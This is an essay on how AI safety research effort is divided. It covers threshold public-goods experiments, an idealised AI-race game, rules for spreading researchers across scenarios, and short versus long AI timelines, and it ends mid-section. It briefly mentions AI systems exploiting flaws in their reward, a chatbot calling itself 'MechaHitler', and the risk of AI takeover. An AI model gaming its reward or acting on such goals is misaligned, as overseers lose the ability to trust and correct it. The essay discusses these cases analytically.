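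Giving up made sense when the risk of loss was 10%. A player who paid a fair share of €20 had €20 left, while a player in a group that paid nothing could expect €36 on average. At 50%, both could expect €20. At 90%, players in a group that paid nothing could expect only €4 each, so all of them would have gained from reaching the target. The high risk made people contribute more, but half the groups still failed to coordinate well enough to reach it.

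The players in that experiment knew how much was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know. They divided 400 students at a German university into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten members. If the group fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

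In the basic version, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other versions, they knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both.

| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average contribution per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 chips |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 chips |
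| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 chips |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 chips |

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but not when only the size of the loss was, because the two kinds of uncertainty create different incentives. If everyone contributes 15 chips towards a known threshold of 150, a student who holds back the five expensive ones saves €5 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. An expensive chip costs the contributor €1 and gives each student about €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. The group as a whole gains €2. This is the free-riding problem from the opening example with slightly different numbers.

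When the students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that missed the threshold each did so because one student gave far less. When they knew the size of the loss but not the threshold, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, yet 82% contributed less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that students in those groups used their announcements to encourage others to contribute.

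Better information can help, but only if it is very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment by the same two researchers, in which 80% of groups succeeded when they knew the threshold was 150. When groups knew only a range, 40% succeeded with 145 to 155, and none did with 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. These results roughly match the incentives, because an extra chip repays its €1 cost to the contributor only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

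Hurlstone and colleagues wanted to know whether a warning could rescue a group that had started out in ignorance. They put 240 people into groups of six and used Milinski's ten-round game, with $40 each and a loss of 90% of whatever a player had kept if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these received a warning that narrowed the range. Judged against $120 in every case, success rates were as follows:

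- Groups that knew the threshold: 90%.
- Groups that received no warning: 30%.
- Groups that learned it was between $84 and $156: 40%.
- Groups that learned it was between $108 and $132: 70%.

With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Even after the more precise warning, only 20% of groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although it would have cost each player just $22 over the whole game.

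No one knows how much safety research would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, or whether any such threshold exists. People cannot agree on the odds either. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups of students did particularly badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. If these results carry over, persuading developers and governments that a catastrophe would be terrible will help less than advocates might hope, because the students did badly even though they understood the loss. Finding out how much precaution is enough would help more, but a rough estimate might make almost no difference.

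Communication helps to some extent. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment on group size and communication in which players inclined to cooperate persevered longer when they could tell one another how they felt about the game's prospects, while committed free-riders ignored these messages. Barrett and Dannenberg are more hopeful about changing the incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, so a country lost more by staying out than it saved by free-riding. Once enough countries had joined, the rest wanted to join too. The Venice statement's proposal to make market access depend on AI safety standards would work the same way, as long as the excluded developer needed the market.

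### An experiment framed as an AI race

The climate games have no prize for getting ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, or the two split the prize if they were level.

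A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback at the end and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 60% for some pairs and 90% for others. The researchers later added pairs with a maximum of 10%. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and neither came true. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

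The rules of the game may explain the first result. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length. If both players always choose Safe, they split the prize and each ends up with 59 units. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and ends up with about 110 units. The chance of losing it is only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Getting slightly ahead is therefore much more profitable than staying level at every level of risk, and a player who expects a rival to try it has a strong reason to do the same.

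The researchers found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But the ratio fell to about 1.3, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a second analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

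The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker still. After both players chose Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. After a player chose Unsafe, the pattern tended to reverse. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these analyses are exploratory and do not establish cause and effect. The experiment suggests that people respond to a rival's behaviour in a race, but it gives little reason to believe that falling behind makes them reckless.

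Other researchers have since given the same game to language models and extended it to more than two companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that the models adopted extreme policies, while people's behaviour varied more. This is a reason not to use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants in such studies.

### From small games to firms and states

Experiments like these are good at isolating a cause. Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned students to the four versions, so knowledge of the threshold very probably explains why some groups succeeded and others failed. The result shows that people don't always cooperate to avoid a shared disaster, even when they understand the danger and can talk about it.

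The success rates in these experiments do not predict how often companies or governments would succeed. Players in the study by Hurlstone and colleagues earned about $20 on average, including a fee for turning up, and it isn't clear whether larger organisations with more to lose would behave better or worse. The students who did not know the threshold contributed about 77 chips per group, although purely self-interested players were predicted to contribute none, and companies that answer to shareholders may be less generous. Governments, however, can negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish those who break an agreement, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students exchanged one set of numbers and then played once.

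The players were also equals, so the experiments leave out the main reason to think a large country might act alone. No student could contribute more than 20 chips towards a threshold of at least 100, so nobody was in the position of the eleventh developer. The experiments therefore cannot test Shulman and Thornley's argument. They are more informative about a group of medium-sized countries or companies, none of which could solve the problem by itself.

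In the AI-race experiment, a reckless winner risked only their own earnings, while a real developer's failure might harm everyone. The climate games include a shared loss but don't reward recklessness. A closer test would offer a prize to the fastest player and impose a loss on the whole group if that player's technology failed.

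## Why effort might be spread over several scenarios

Free-riding reduces the total amount of safety research. Researchers also have to divide their effort among the scenarios they might prepare for. The simplest policy, putting everyone on the most likely scenario, is often a poor one because the hundredth person working on a scenario usually adds less than the fifth.

### The allocation rule

Suppose researchers have described several scenarios, exactly one of which will come about. The good that effort does in each scenario depends on:

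- *p*, the credence that the scenario will come about;
- *v*, what success would be worth in it;
- *f*(*x*), the return to effort, meaning how much success *x* researchers would achieve.

If work on one scenario is useless in the others, the expected value of all the work is the sum of *p* × *v* × *f*(*x*) over the scenarios. The task is to maximize this sum with a fixed number of researchers.

One more person in a scenario adds about *p* × *v* × *f*′(*x*), where *f*′(*x*) is the slope of the return curve at the current level of effort. If this marginal value were higher in one scenario than in another, moving a person from the second to the first would increase the total. When effort is divided in the best way, no such move can help, so the marginal value is equal in every scenario that gets any effort. A scenario gets nobody if even its first researcher would add less than one more person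 would add elsewhere.

A scenario's leverage, *v* × *f*′(*x*), is how much an extra unit of effort improves the outcome if that scenario comes about. The rule is therefore to equalise credence times leverage across scenarios.

The best division of effort depends on the shape of *f*. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount, so going from 5 people to 10 achieves as much as going from 50 to 100. The slope is then 1/*x*, so *p* × *v*/*x* has to be equal across scenarios. If success is worth the same in every scenario, effort should be proportional to credence.

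If two scenarios have credences of 70% and 30%, the best division of 100 researchers is 70 and 30. Suppose instead that 95 work on the first and 5 on the second. One more person would add 0.7/95, or about 0.0074, by joining the first group and 0.3/5, or 0.06, by joining the second, so they would do about eight times as much good working on the less likely scenario. The 95:5 division also wastes effort, since 72 researchers divided 70:30 would achieve as much as these 100.

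The newcomer doesn't need an exact credence to make this choice. With 95 people on one scenario and 5 on the other, the second is the better choice for anyone who gives it more than a 5% chance. A researcher who puts it at 10% and one who puts it at 60% should both choose it. The value of success would also change the best division of the 100 people. If success in the second scenario were worth twice as much, the best division would be about 54 and 46.

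The advice changes if returns diminish more slowly. The table keeps the same credences and compares three return curves.

| Returns to effort | Best division of 100 people | Value of one more person on the second scenario, relative to the first, at 95 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 70 and 30 | 8.1 times |
| Square root | 84 and 16 | 1.9 times |
| Linear | 100 and 0 | 0.4 times |

If returns are linear, the hundredth person to work on a scenario adds as much as the first, so everyone should work on the likelier scenario no matter how many people already do. The case for spreading effort therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish.

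The logarithmic curve cannot be right for very small numbers of researchers, because it makes leaving a scenario with none infinitely bad. Replacing log *x* with log(1 + *x*) fixes this. With the new curve, the best split of 100 researchers between two scenarios assigns nobody to a scenario with a credence below about 1%.

### How quickly returns diminish

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that returns are roughly logarithmic in any area with many dissimilar problems, such as a research field, because problems vary enormously in difficulty and people tend to solve the easier ones first. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached the same law in 1978 from the history of science. He observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, as would happen if returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt finds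 a similar pattern in American drug approvals, though he notes that the exhaustion of easy targets may not be the whole explanation.

The law is least reliable at the start of a field, which is where it would matter most here. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in new ones. It isn't clear how well a count of first-rate contributors measures progress. Still, a scenario with five people working on it is a new field, and with square-root returns the newcomer's advantage in the example falls from eight times to less than two. That advantage could easily disappear if the newcomer's skills suited the first scenario better.

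In *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, Dickens (2016) doubts that returns diminish fast enough to justify spreading money widely, even for a large foundation. He recommends that a foundation concentrate on the few causes it thinks most effective. He is writing about charitable causes, which may have room for far more money than a research topic has for people, but his point is still useful for small contributors. One researcher's work barely lowers the returns to further effort on any scenario, so she has little reason to divide her own week 70 to 30. Researchers can spread their effort as a group while each of them specialises.

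### What publicness adds

A purely self-interested planner would also spread effort. Suppose a company's safety methods protect only its own customers, and its rivals keep their methods secret. With ten researchers and the same credences and logarithmic returns, the company would put seven people on the first scenario and three on the second. Diminishing returns are enough to explain this split without the theory of public goods.

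The company can ignore what its rivals study because it cannot use their results. If everyone's results are public, what matters is the total number of people working on each scenario. With 95 already on the first scenario and 5 on the second, all ten of the company's researchers should go to the second. So should about the next 25, since an additional researcher is equally valuable in either scenario only when the second has about 40 people. A funder would be right to divide her own grants 70 to 30 if nobody else funded anything.

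Private incentives also affect where the gaps are, because companies already pay for safety research that helps them sell a product. Suppose 95 people work on the first scenario because companies profit from it, and the companies would replace anyone who left. An extra volunteer then adds less than the 0.0074 in the example, and perhaps nothing. Outsiders can expect to add most in scenarios where the private reward for research is low.

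### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, takes this reasoning further in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system to be released before it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow the release anyway.

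Wei Dai's examples of legible problems include an AI that says it wants humans to go extinct and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. A follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists many problems he considers less widely understood. For example, the power AI gives people might corrupt their values, and AI systems might not be competent at philosophy, which matters if people rely on them for advice about what is worth wanting.

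The argument implies that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm. Solving such a problem removes a reason to wait, so advanced AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time for the illegible problems. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because decision-makers will then wait for a solution. Wei Dai thinks researchers should usually make a problem legible before trying to solve it, since developers are unlikely to adopt the answer to a problem they don't recognise.

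Commenters disputed the assumption that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another argued that Anthropic would not delay an AI system just because the document describing its intended character was mediocre, so improving that document makes the system safer without bringing its release forward. Wei Dai replied that the original argument still applies to whichever problems hold up a release. That limits the argument to those problems, so a researcher has to know which they are.

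Legible problems may also be easier to solve. The commenter who discussed Anthropic thinks safety work will be most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems in experiments and test their solutions. Legible work can also help with later problems. Wei Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, the view that aligning present models builds the knowledge needed to align much more capable ones. Some problems may also be obscure because they aren't important. One commenter suggested that many philosophical problems could wait until after advanced AI arrives, as long as people could still correct it.

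The claim that legible work does harm thus needs strong assumptions about how leaders behave. The weaker claim that outsiders add little to it assumes only that companies will pay to solve problems that would otherwise keep a product off the market. This is enough to favour neglected problems, as long as they are important and somebody can make progress on them.

Companies may also ignore findings that bring them no reward. In a comment on Wei Dai's list, one reader argued that AI companies would refuse a complete solution to the deepest problems in ethics even if handed one, because markets select only research that serves markets. Another replied that the heads of the leading companies would gladly accept a way to avoid losing control of AI, since they would die in the catastrophe too.

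A safety method can be too expensive for any one developer to discover but still worth adopting once someone else has published it. Suppose a method costs $50 million to discover and $1 million to adopt, and is worth $5 million to each developer. No developer will pay for the discovery, but every developer will adopt the published result. The low private reward is then the reason outsiders should do the research. If adoption costs $10 million instead, perhaps because the method makes the product slower, developers won't use it unless a law or their customers give them a reason to.

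The allocation rule can include this risk as a lower value of *v*. If developers are sure to use findings about the first scenario but have only a one-in-ten chance of using findings about the second, the newcomer's 0.06 falls to 0.006, below the 0.0074 available in the crowded scenario. Someone choosing neglected work should therefore ask who would use the result and what they would have to give up to use it.

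### A portfolio of assumptions

People can be uncertain about how advanced AI will work as well as when it will arrive. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommended that research teams start from different assumptions, so that at least some of those assumptions would turn out to be right. One such assumption is that future AI will resemble present systems, in which case experiments on today's systems should reveal problems and solutions that carry over. Work from first principles has a better chance of remaining useful if future AI turns out to be different.

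Krakovna identified several other ways teams could differ. They could define a safety concept directly, as one group did by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables to measure an AI's impact, or have a system learn the concept from human feedback. They could study a unified agent or a modular system whose separately trained parts check one another. They could also approach the same problem at different levels of abstraction. Krakovna thought work on AI systems exploiting flaws in their reward was too abstract and needed more experiments, while work on side effects needed a clearer definition of a side effect.

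Under this approach, a project with a modest chance of success can be worth funding because no other project shares its assumptions. Krakovna defended the controversial theoretical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, on these grounds. Her list of neglected topics, which included modular AI and less popular learning algorithms, reflects the field in 2017, before large language models came to dominate it. She also suggested that funders might screen proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery. That suggestion is less dated, since a lottery limits how much funders' assumptions affect what gets studied.

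Variety is particularly valuable for a single-best-effort good, where one success is enough. Suppose five teams each have a 20% chance of solving alignment. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If they all use the same method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is only 20%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but independent successes are less likely to coincide, and a second success adds little when everyone can already use the first team's method.

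Real teams fall between these extremes because they share some assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that future AI will resemble present systems, and all five teams' methods fail if it doesn't. If it does, each method has an independent 40% chance of working. Each team then has a 20% chance of success overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%. Adding more teams cannot raise that chance above 50% unless at least one of them uses a method that doesn't rely on the resemblance.

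An approach can deserve support even if it is less likely to work than the leading one. If four teams already share a method with a 20% chance of working, a fifth team using it doesn't improve the odds of success. If the fifth team instead tries an independent method with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one method works rises to 24%.

Variety becomes a disadvantage when every developer has to succeed. If five developers each use an independent method that is 95% reliable, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is about 77%. If they all use the same 95% reliable method, and it works for all of them or for none, the chance is 95%. Variety is useful while researchers are searching for a method, but developers may be safer if they then all adopt the best one.

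### Argmax and softmax

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech make a more general case for spreading effort in an essay on how effective altruists choose causes. They describe the movement's usual advice as "argmax", a mathematical term for picking the option with the highest score. People compare causes and recommend that everyone work on the best one. Kulveit and Leech instead propose "softmax", which gives every option a share of the effort and gives better options larger shares. Someone choosing restaurants by softmax might visit the best one about 70% of the time, the second best 20% and the third best 5%.

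Each option's share is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the option's score and T is a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.4, two options with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 get shares of 73% and 27%. Raising the temperature to 10 makes the shares almost equal, and lowering it to 0.1 gives the better option 98%. Kulveit and Leech recommend starting at a high temperature, when little is known, and lowering it as people learn which options work.

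Kulveit and Leech think argmax, or putting all effort into the option that seems best, causes several problems. A favoured cause can run short of mentors and managers if everybody rushes into it. People who are sure they already know the best option don't look for others. The option that seems best is also likely to be one whose value people have overestimated, so putting everything into it magnifies the error. When two options are close, small pieces of news can make people switch back and forth between them, and Kulveit and Leech report that some have lost years this way.

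The advice to spread effort over several scenarios follows from the difference between marginal and total allocation. A single donor needs to know only how much good the next dollar would do. A whole community has to consider how the returns to each option change as more effort goes into it, because the community's own decisions determine how crowded each option becomes. Some people should therefore work on the second- and third-ranked options even if everyone agrees on the ranking. They don't have to pretend that their work is the top priority, or persuade themselves that advanced AI is further away than they think it is.

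One reply is that a competent maximiser already takes crowding into account. Kulveit and Leech concede in an appendix that perfectly informed and coordinated people could get all the benefits of softmax from "enlightened argmax", which accounts for each person's skills and the limits of each field. The allocation rule is a maximiser of this kind, since it selects the best division of effort rather than the best single scenario. Softmax gives the same division under logarithmic returns if each scenario's score is the logarithm of *p* × *v* and the temperature is 1. With any other scores or temperature, nothing guarantees that the softmax shares match how quickly returns diminish. Kulveit and Leech call the analogy with formal methods inexact.

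Softmax can still help people who choose at the same time without talking to one another. In the example with 95 researchers on one scenario and 5 on the other, each of the 95 can calculate that moving would be worth about eight times as much as staying. If they all move, nobody is left on the likelier scenario, but if each moves with a probability of about one in four, the split ends up close to 70 and 30. Researchers who announce their plans could reach the same result without randomness by moving one at a time until moving is worth no more than staying.

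One commenter believed that more effective altruists should work on AI alignment, and worried that readers would take the essay as a reason for fewer to do so. Kulveit and Leech replied that they both spend most of their time on AI. The case for spreading effort does not establish which options have too many people.

### When returns increase

An extra worker sometimes achieves more than the one before. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators for what they call "myopic marginalism", which is predicting that the next donation will do about as much good as the last. They imagine a farmer who wants to clear a rock that is too heavy for one person but not for two. The first worker alone achieves nothing, so a farmer who expected the same of the second would hire no one and leave the rock in place.

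Many social changes have a similar tipping point. Footbinding in China lasted for about a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Campaigners who persuaded the first few families seemed to achieve almost nothing, but the eventual success depended on them. Côté and Steuwer write about charity, not AI, but founding a research field may work the same way. A field may need at least 20 people before they can review one another's work or train newcomers. If so, the sixth person on the neglected scenario adds nothing instead of 0.06, and a researcher acting alone should join the 95. But 15 people who moved together would bring the neglected scenario up to 20, and they might achieve a great deal.

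Spreading effort evenly can be the worst policy in such cases. If each of five scenarios needs 40 people to make any progress, 100 researchers can make progress on two of them, but on none if they put 20 people on each. How neglected a scenario is then becomes a poor guide to whether one more person can help, and funders do better to support whole teams or find out who else would join.

Côté and Steuwer discuss a possible remedy, the Shapley value, which measures a person's contribution by averaging what they would add over every order in which the group could have formed. Each of the two workers gets half the credit for the rock, since each is equally likely to arrive second. The method requires knowing how many people the job takes, which nobody knows for most social changes.

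Uncertainty about the tipping point makes the problem less severe for people who care about everyone. If the tipping point is equally likely to be any number from 6 to 45 people, each of the next 40 to join has a one in 40 chance of being the person who reaches it. Barrett and Dannenberg's students faced similar odds and mostly held back, but each of them received only a tenth of the benefit. A researcher who counts the benefit to the whole world may find a one in 40 chance well worth taking. Côté and Steuwer would object that people rarely have grounds for any such range. They conclude that there is often too little evidence to rank lumpy projects against those with steady returns, so donors may reasonably support either.

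AI safety could have increasing returns for another reason. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* suggests that because AI could go wrong in many separate ways, a long pause in development might be worth disproportionately more than a short one. Suppose a society faces ten independent problems, each with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody solves it. With all ten unsolved, the chance of survival is about 0.1%. Solving one raises it to 0.2%, but solving the last raises it from 50% to 100%. Returns are nearly constant if the problems are much less dangerous. If each has only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, solving the first adds about three percentage points to the chance of survival and solving the last adds five.

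These problems all arise within one scenario, so solutions to them multiply one another's value. The values of work on different scenarios are added, because only one scenario will come about. *When causes multiply* derives a rule for the multiplying case, which is to divide resources in proportion to how strongly the outcome responds to a percentage increase in each input. Suppose the value of a safety programme is the number of people developing methods times the number helping companies adopt them. With 100 people, splitting them 50–50 gives a value of 2,500, while splitting them 95–5 gives 475. A team preparing for a single future may therefore need several kinds of work, even if it has no reason to prepare for any other.

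### When effort changes the odds

The allocation rule takes the credences as given, but some work affects which scenario comes about. For example, a treaty that slows an AI race makes a gradual scenario more likely. The value of such work includes the change in probability multiplied by the difference in how well the two scenarios would go. This value can be large even if the work doesn't improve the outcome within either scenario.

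Preparation can also bring advanced AI forward by accident. Wei Dai argues that solving legible problems may do this. A commenter on his essay went further, suggesting that safety researchers help to make AI arrive soon by planning for it to arrive soon. There is little evidence on how strong this effect is, and commercial competition seems a much more powerful cause.

*When capabilities work is the safe bet* goes further, arguing that someone who believes large language models are unusually easy to align may have good reason to make them more capable, so that they become superintelligent before a more dangerous kind of AI does. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the first superintelligence will be a language model, and that the risk of disaster is 20% if it is and 80% if it isn't. The overall risk is then 32%. Safety research that cuts the risk from language models by a tenth, to 18%, lowers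 the overall risk to 30.4%, while making language models a tenth more likely to come first, at 88%, lowers it to 27.2%.

The post describes its numbers as arbitrary and notes that, with so many people already trying to advance language models, one more person might have little effect on which kind of AI comes first. Faster development could also cancel the benefit by leaving less time for safety research. In the example, if this raised the risk from language models from 20% to about 24%, advancing them would be no better than the safety research.

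The calculation also depends on which kind of AI someone believes is safer, and well-meaning people disagree about that. Someone who thinks language models are more dangerous could use the same reasoning to speed up the alternatives. Efforts to speed up each kind would then tend to cancel out in their effect on which comes first, but both would make superintelligence arrive sooner.

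## Whether to work on short or long timelines

Researchers who choose between scenarios argue most about timelines, meaning the time until AI reaches a given level of capability. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that the natural policy of preparing for the arrival date one thinks most likely could leave too little work on early arrival, even though he accepted that AI was much more likely to arrive late.

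### Cotton-Barratt's model

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared two problems. The "AI-soon" problem is to make roughly human-level AI safe if it arrives by 2035, and the "AI-later" problem is to make it safe if it arrives in the following 50 years. He assumed that nobody knows which problem people will face, that extra work has diminishing returns, and that more people will work on AI safety in future. Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, but researchers in later decades can also help prepare for a late one. An extra year of work now therefore adds more if AI comes early, because less other work will have been done by then.

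Returns diminish in this model because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose it could take anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then adds one-third to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 also adds one-third, but takes ten times as much work. The value of an extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the relevant work that people will have done by the time AI arrives.

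With S for AI-soon and L for AI-later, the value of extra work on each problem compares as follows:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem and *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it. Cotton-Barratt expected *n* to be higher for AI-soon because people have a better idea of what will be useful in the near future. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated these ratios and another that he used in a second model.

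| Ratio | Median estimate | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later: p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later: n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work before AI arrives, later to soon: r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon: h(L)/h(S) | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one. For example, suppose early arrival has a 10% chance and late arrival 45%, and researchers will do 1,000 years of work before an early arrival or 10,000 before a late one. An extra year of work is then worth 0.10 × 1.5/1,000, or 0.00015, on the early scenario and 0.45 × 1/10,000, or 0.000045, on the late one.

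This first model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. The second model assumes the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work. If a grant raises the total work done so far on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher until AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same at any date, so future researchers no longer reduce the value of work on the late scenario. The comparison becomes:

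v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Suppose people have done 100 years of work on the early scenario and 300 on the late one. An extra year raises the early total by 1% and the late total by a third of 1%. After weighting by the same probabilities, an extra year on the late scenario is 1.5 times as valuable as one on the early scenario.

Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. He concluded that neither scenario was hundreds of times more valuable to work on than the other, so an unusually good project in either would often beat a typical project in the other. He also concluded that people preparing for late arrival should mostly try to attract more researchers and, more tentatively, that early arrival deserved more work than it was getting.

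The estimates vary too much to support a precise answer. Using the lowest figure for every ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that a different return curve could also change the result substantially.

He suspected that embarrassment would also keep people away from early scenarios. A researcher might be right to spend 20 years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening, but the work would probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

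### Current forecasts

Many forecasters now expect advanced AI well before 2035, so researchers are choosing whether to prepare for it to arrive within a few years or in a decade or more. Many of these forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

One of the most recent forecasts is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group revised its forecasts on 10 November after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that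 their modelling might contain errors, although they doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

The table compares that forecast with five others. Kokotajlo's is from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) describes the forecasts by the LEAP panel and the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field. Demis Hassabis's forecast is from Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), and Shane Legg's is from Inc. Russia.

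| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would have to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top-10% experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median of mid-2028 |
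| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |
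| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | November 2026 | AGI, with no definition in the report | 65% chance by 2028 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI might replace the researchers at an AI company in 2027 and still take years to meet the LEAP panel's standard, which covers almost all non-physical work and limits the cost. Lee criticizes the *State of AI Report* because nobody will be able to score a prediction of AGI that doesn't define the term.

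Forecasts have been getting shorter. Legg's previous figure was 50%, and as recently as December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). On 19 November, Croxton reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress by even more than AI experts did. Todd found that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results are a reason to give the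 LEAP panel's median less weight, but accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that because experts continue to disagree, everyone should spread their credence over many years. Choosing a narrow range means being nearly certain that equally informed people are wrong.

The first model can show how much someone's credence in each scenario matters when choosing between them. Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers, with 800 preparing for AI within five years and 200 preparing for AI that arrives later. After five years, the 800 will have done 4,000 researcher-years of work on the early scenario. If AI hasn't arrived by then, all 1,000 turn to the late scenario. If it arrives ten years after that, the late scenario will have had 11,000 researcher-years, nearly three times as many as the early one, even though only a fifth of the field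 works on it today.

Ord thinks there is about a one in five chance of AI within five years, and Greenblatt gives a similar event about a one in two chance. If all this work is equally relevant, Ord's forecast makes work on the late scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one, while Greenblatt's makes work on the early scenario 2.75 times as valuable as work on the late one. Their different forecasts could therefore explain much of their disagreement about what people should work on.

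The calculation doesn't apply to projects that have to start now. If a research field takes 15 years to mature, people who begin in five years won't have it ready in time. Ord's concern about slow projects is strongest in cases like this, because future researchers cannot make up for today's neglect.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought, a research organisation, replied in January 2026 to people who think early scenarios offer the most leverage. It accepts that early scenarios are more neglected and have a higher risk of AI takeover, but thinks people overlook several advantages of later ones. It compares worlds in which AI is doing all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and sets aside how likely each one is.

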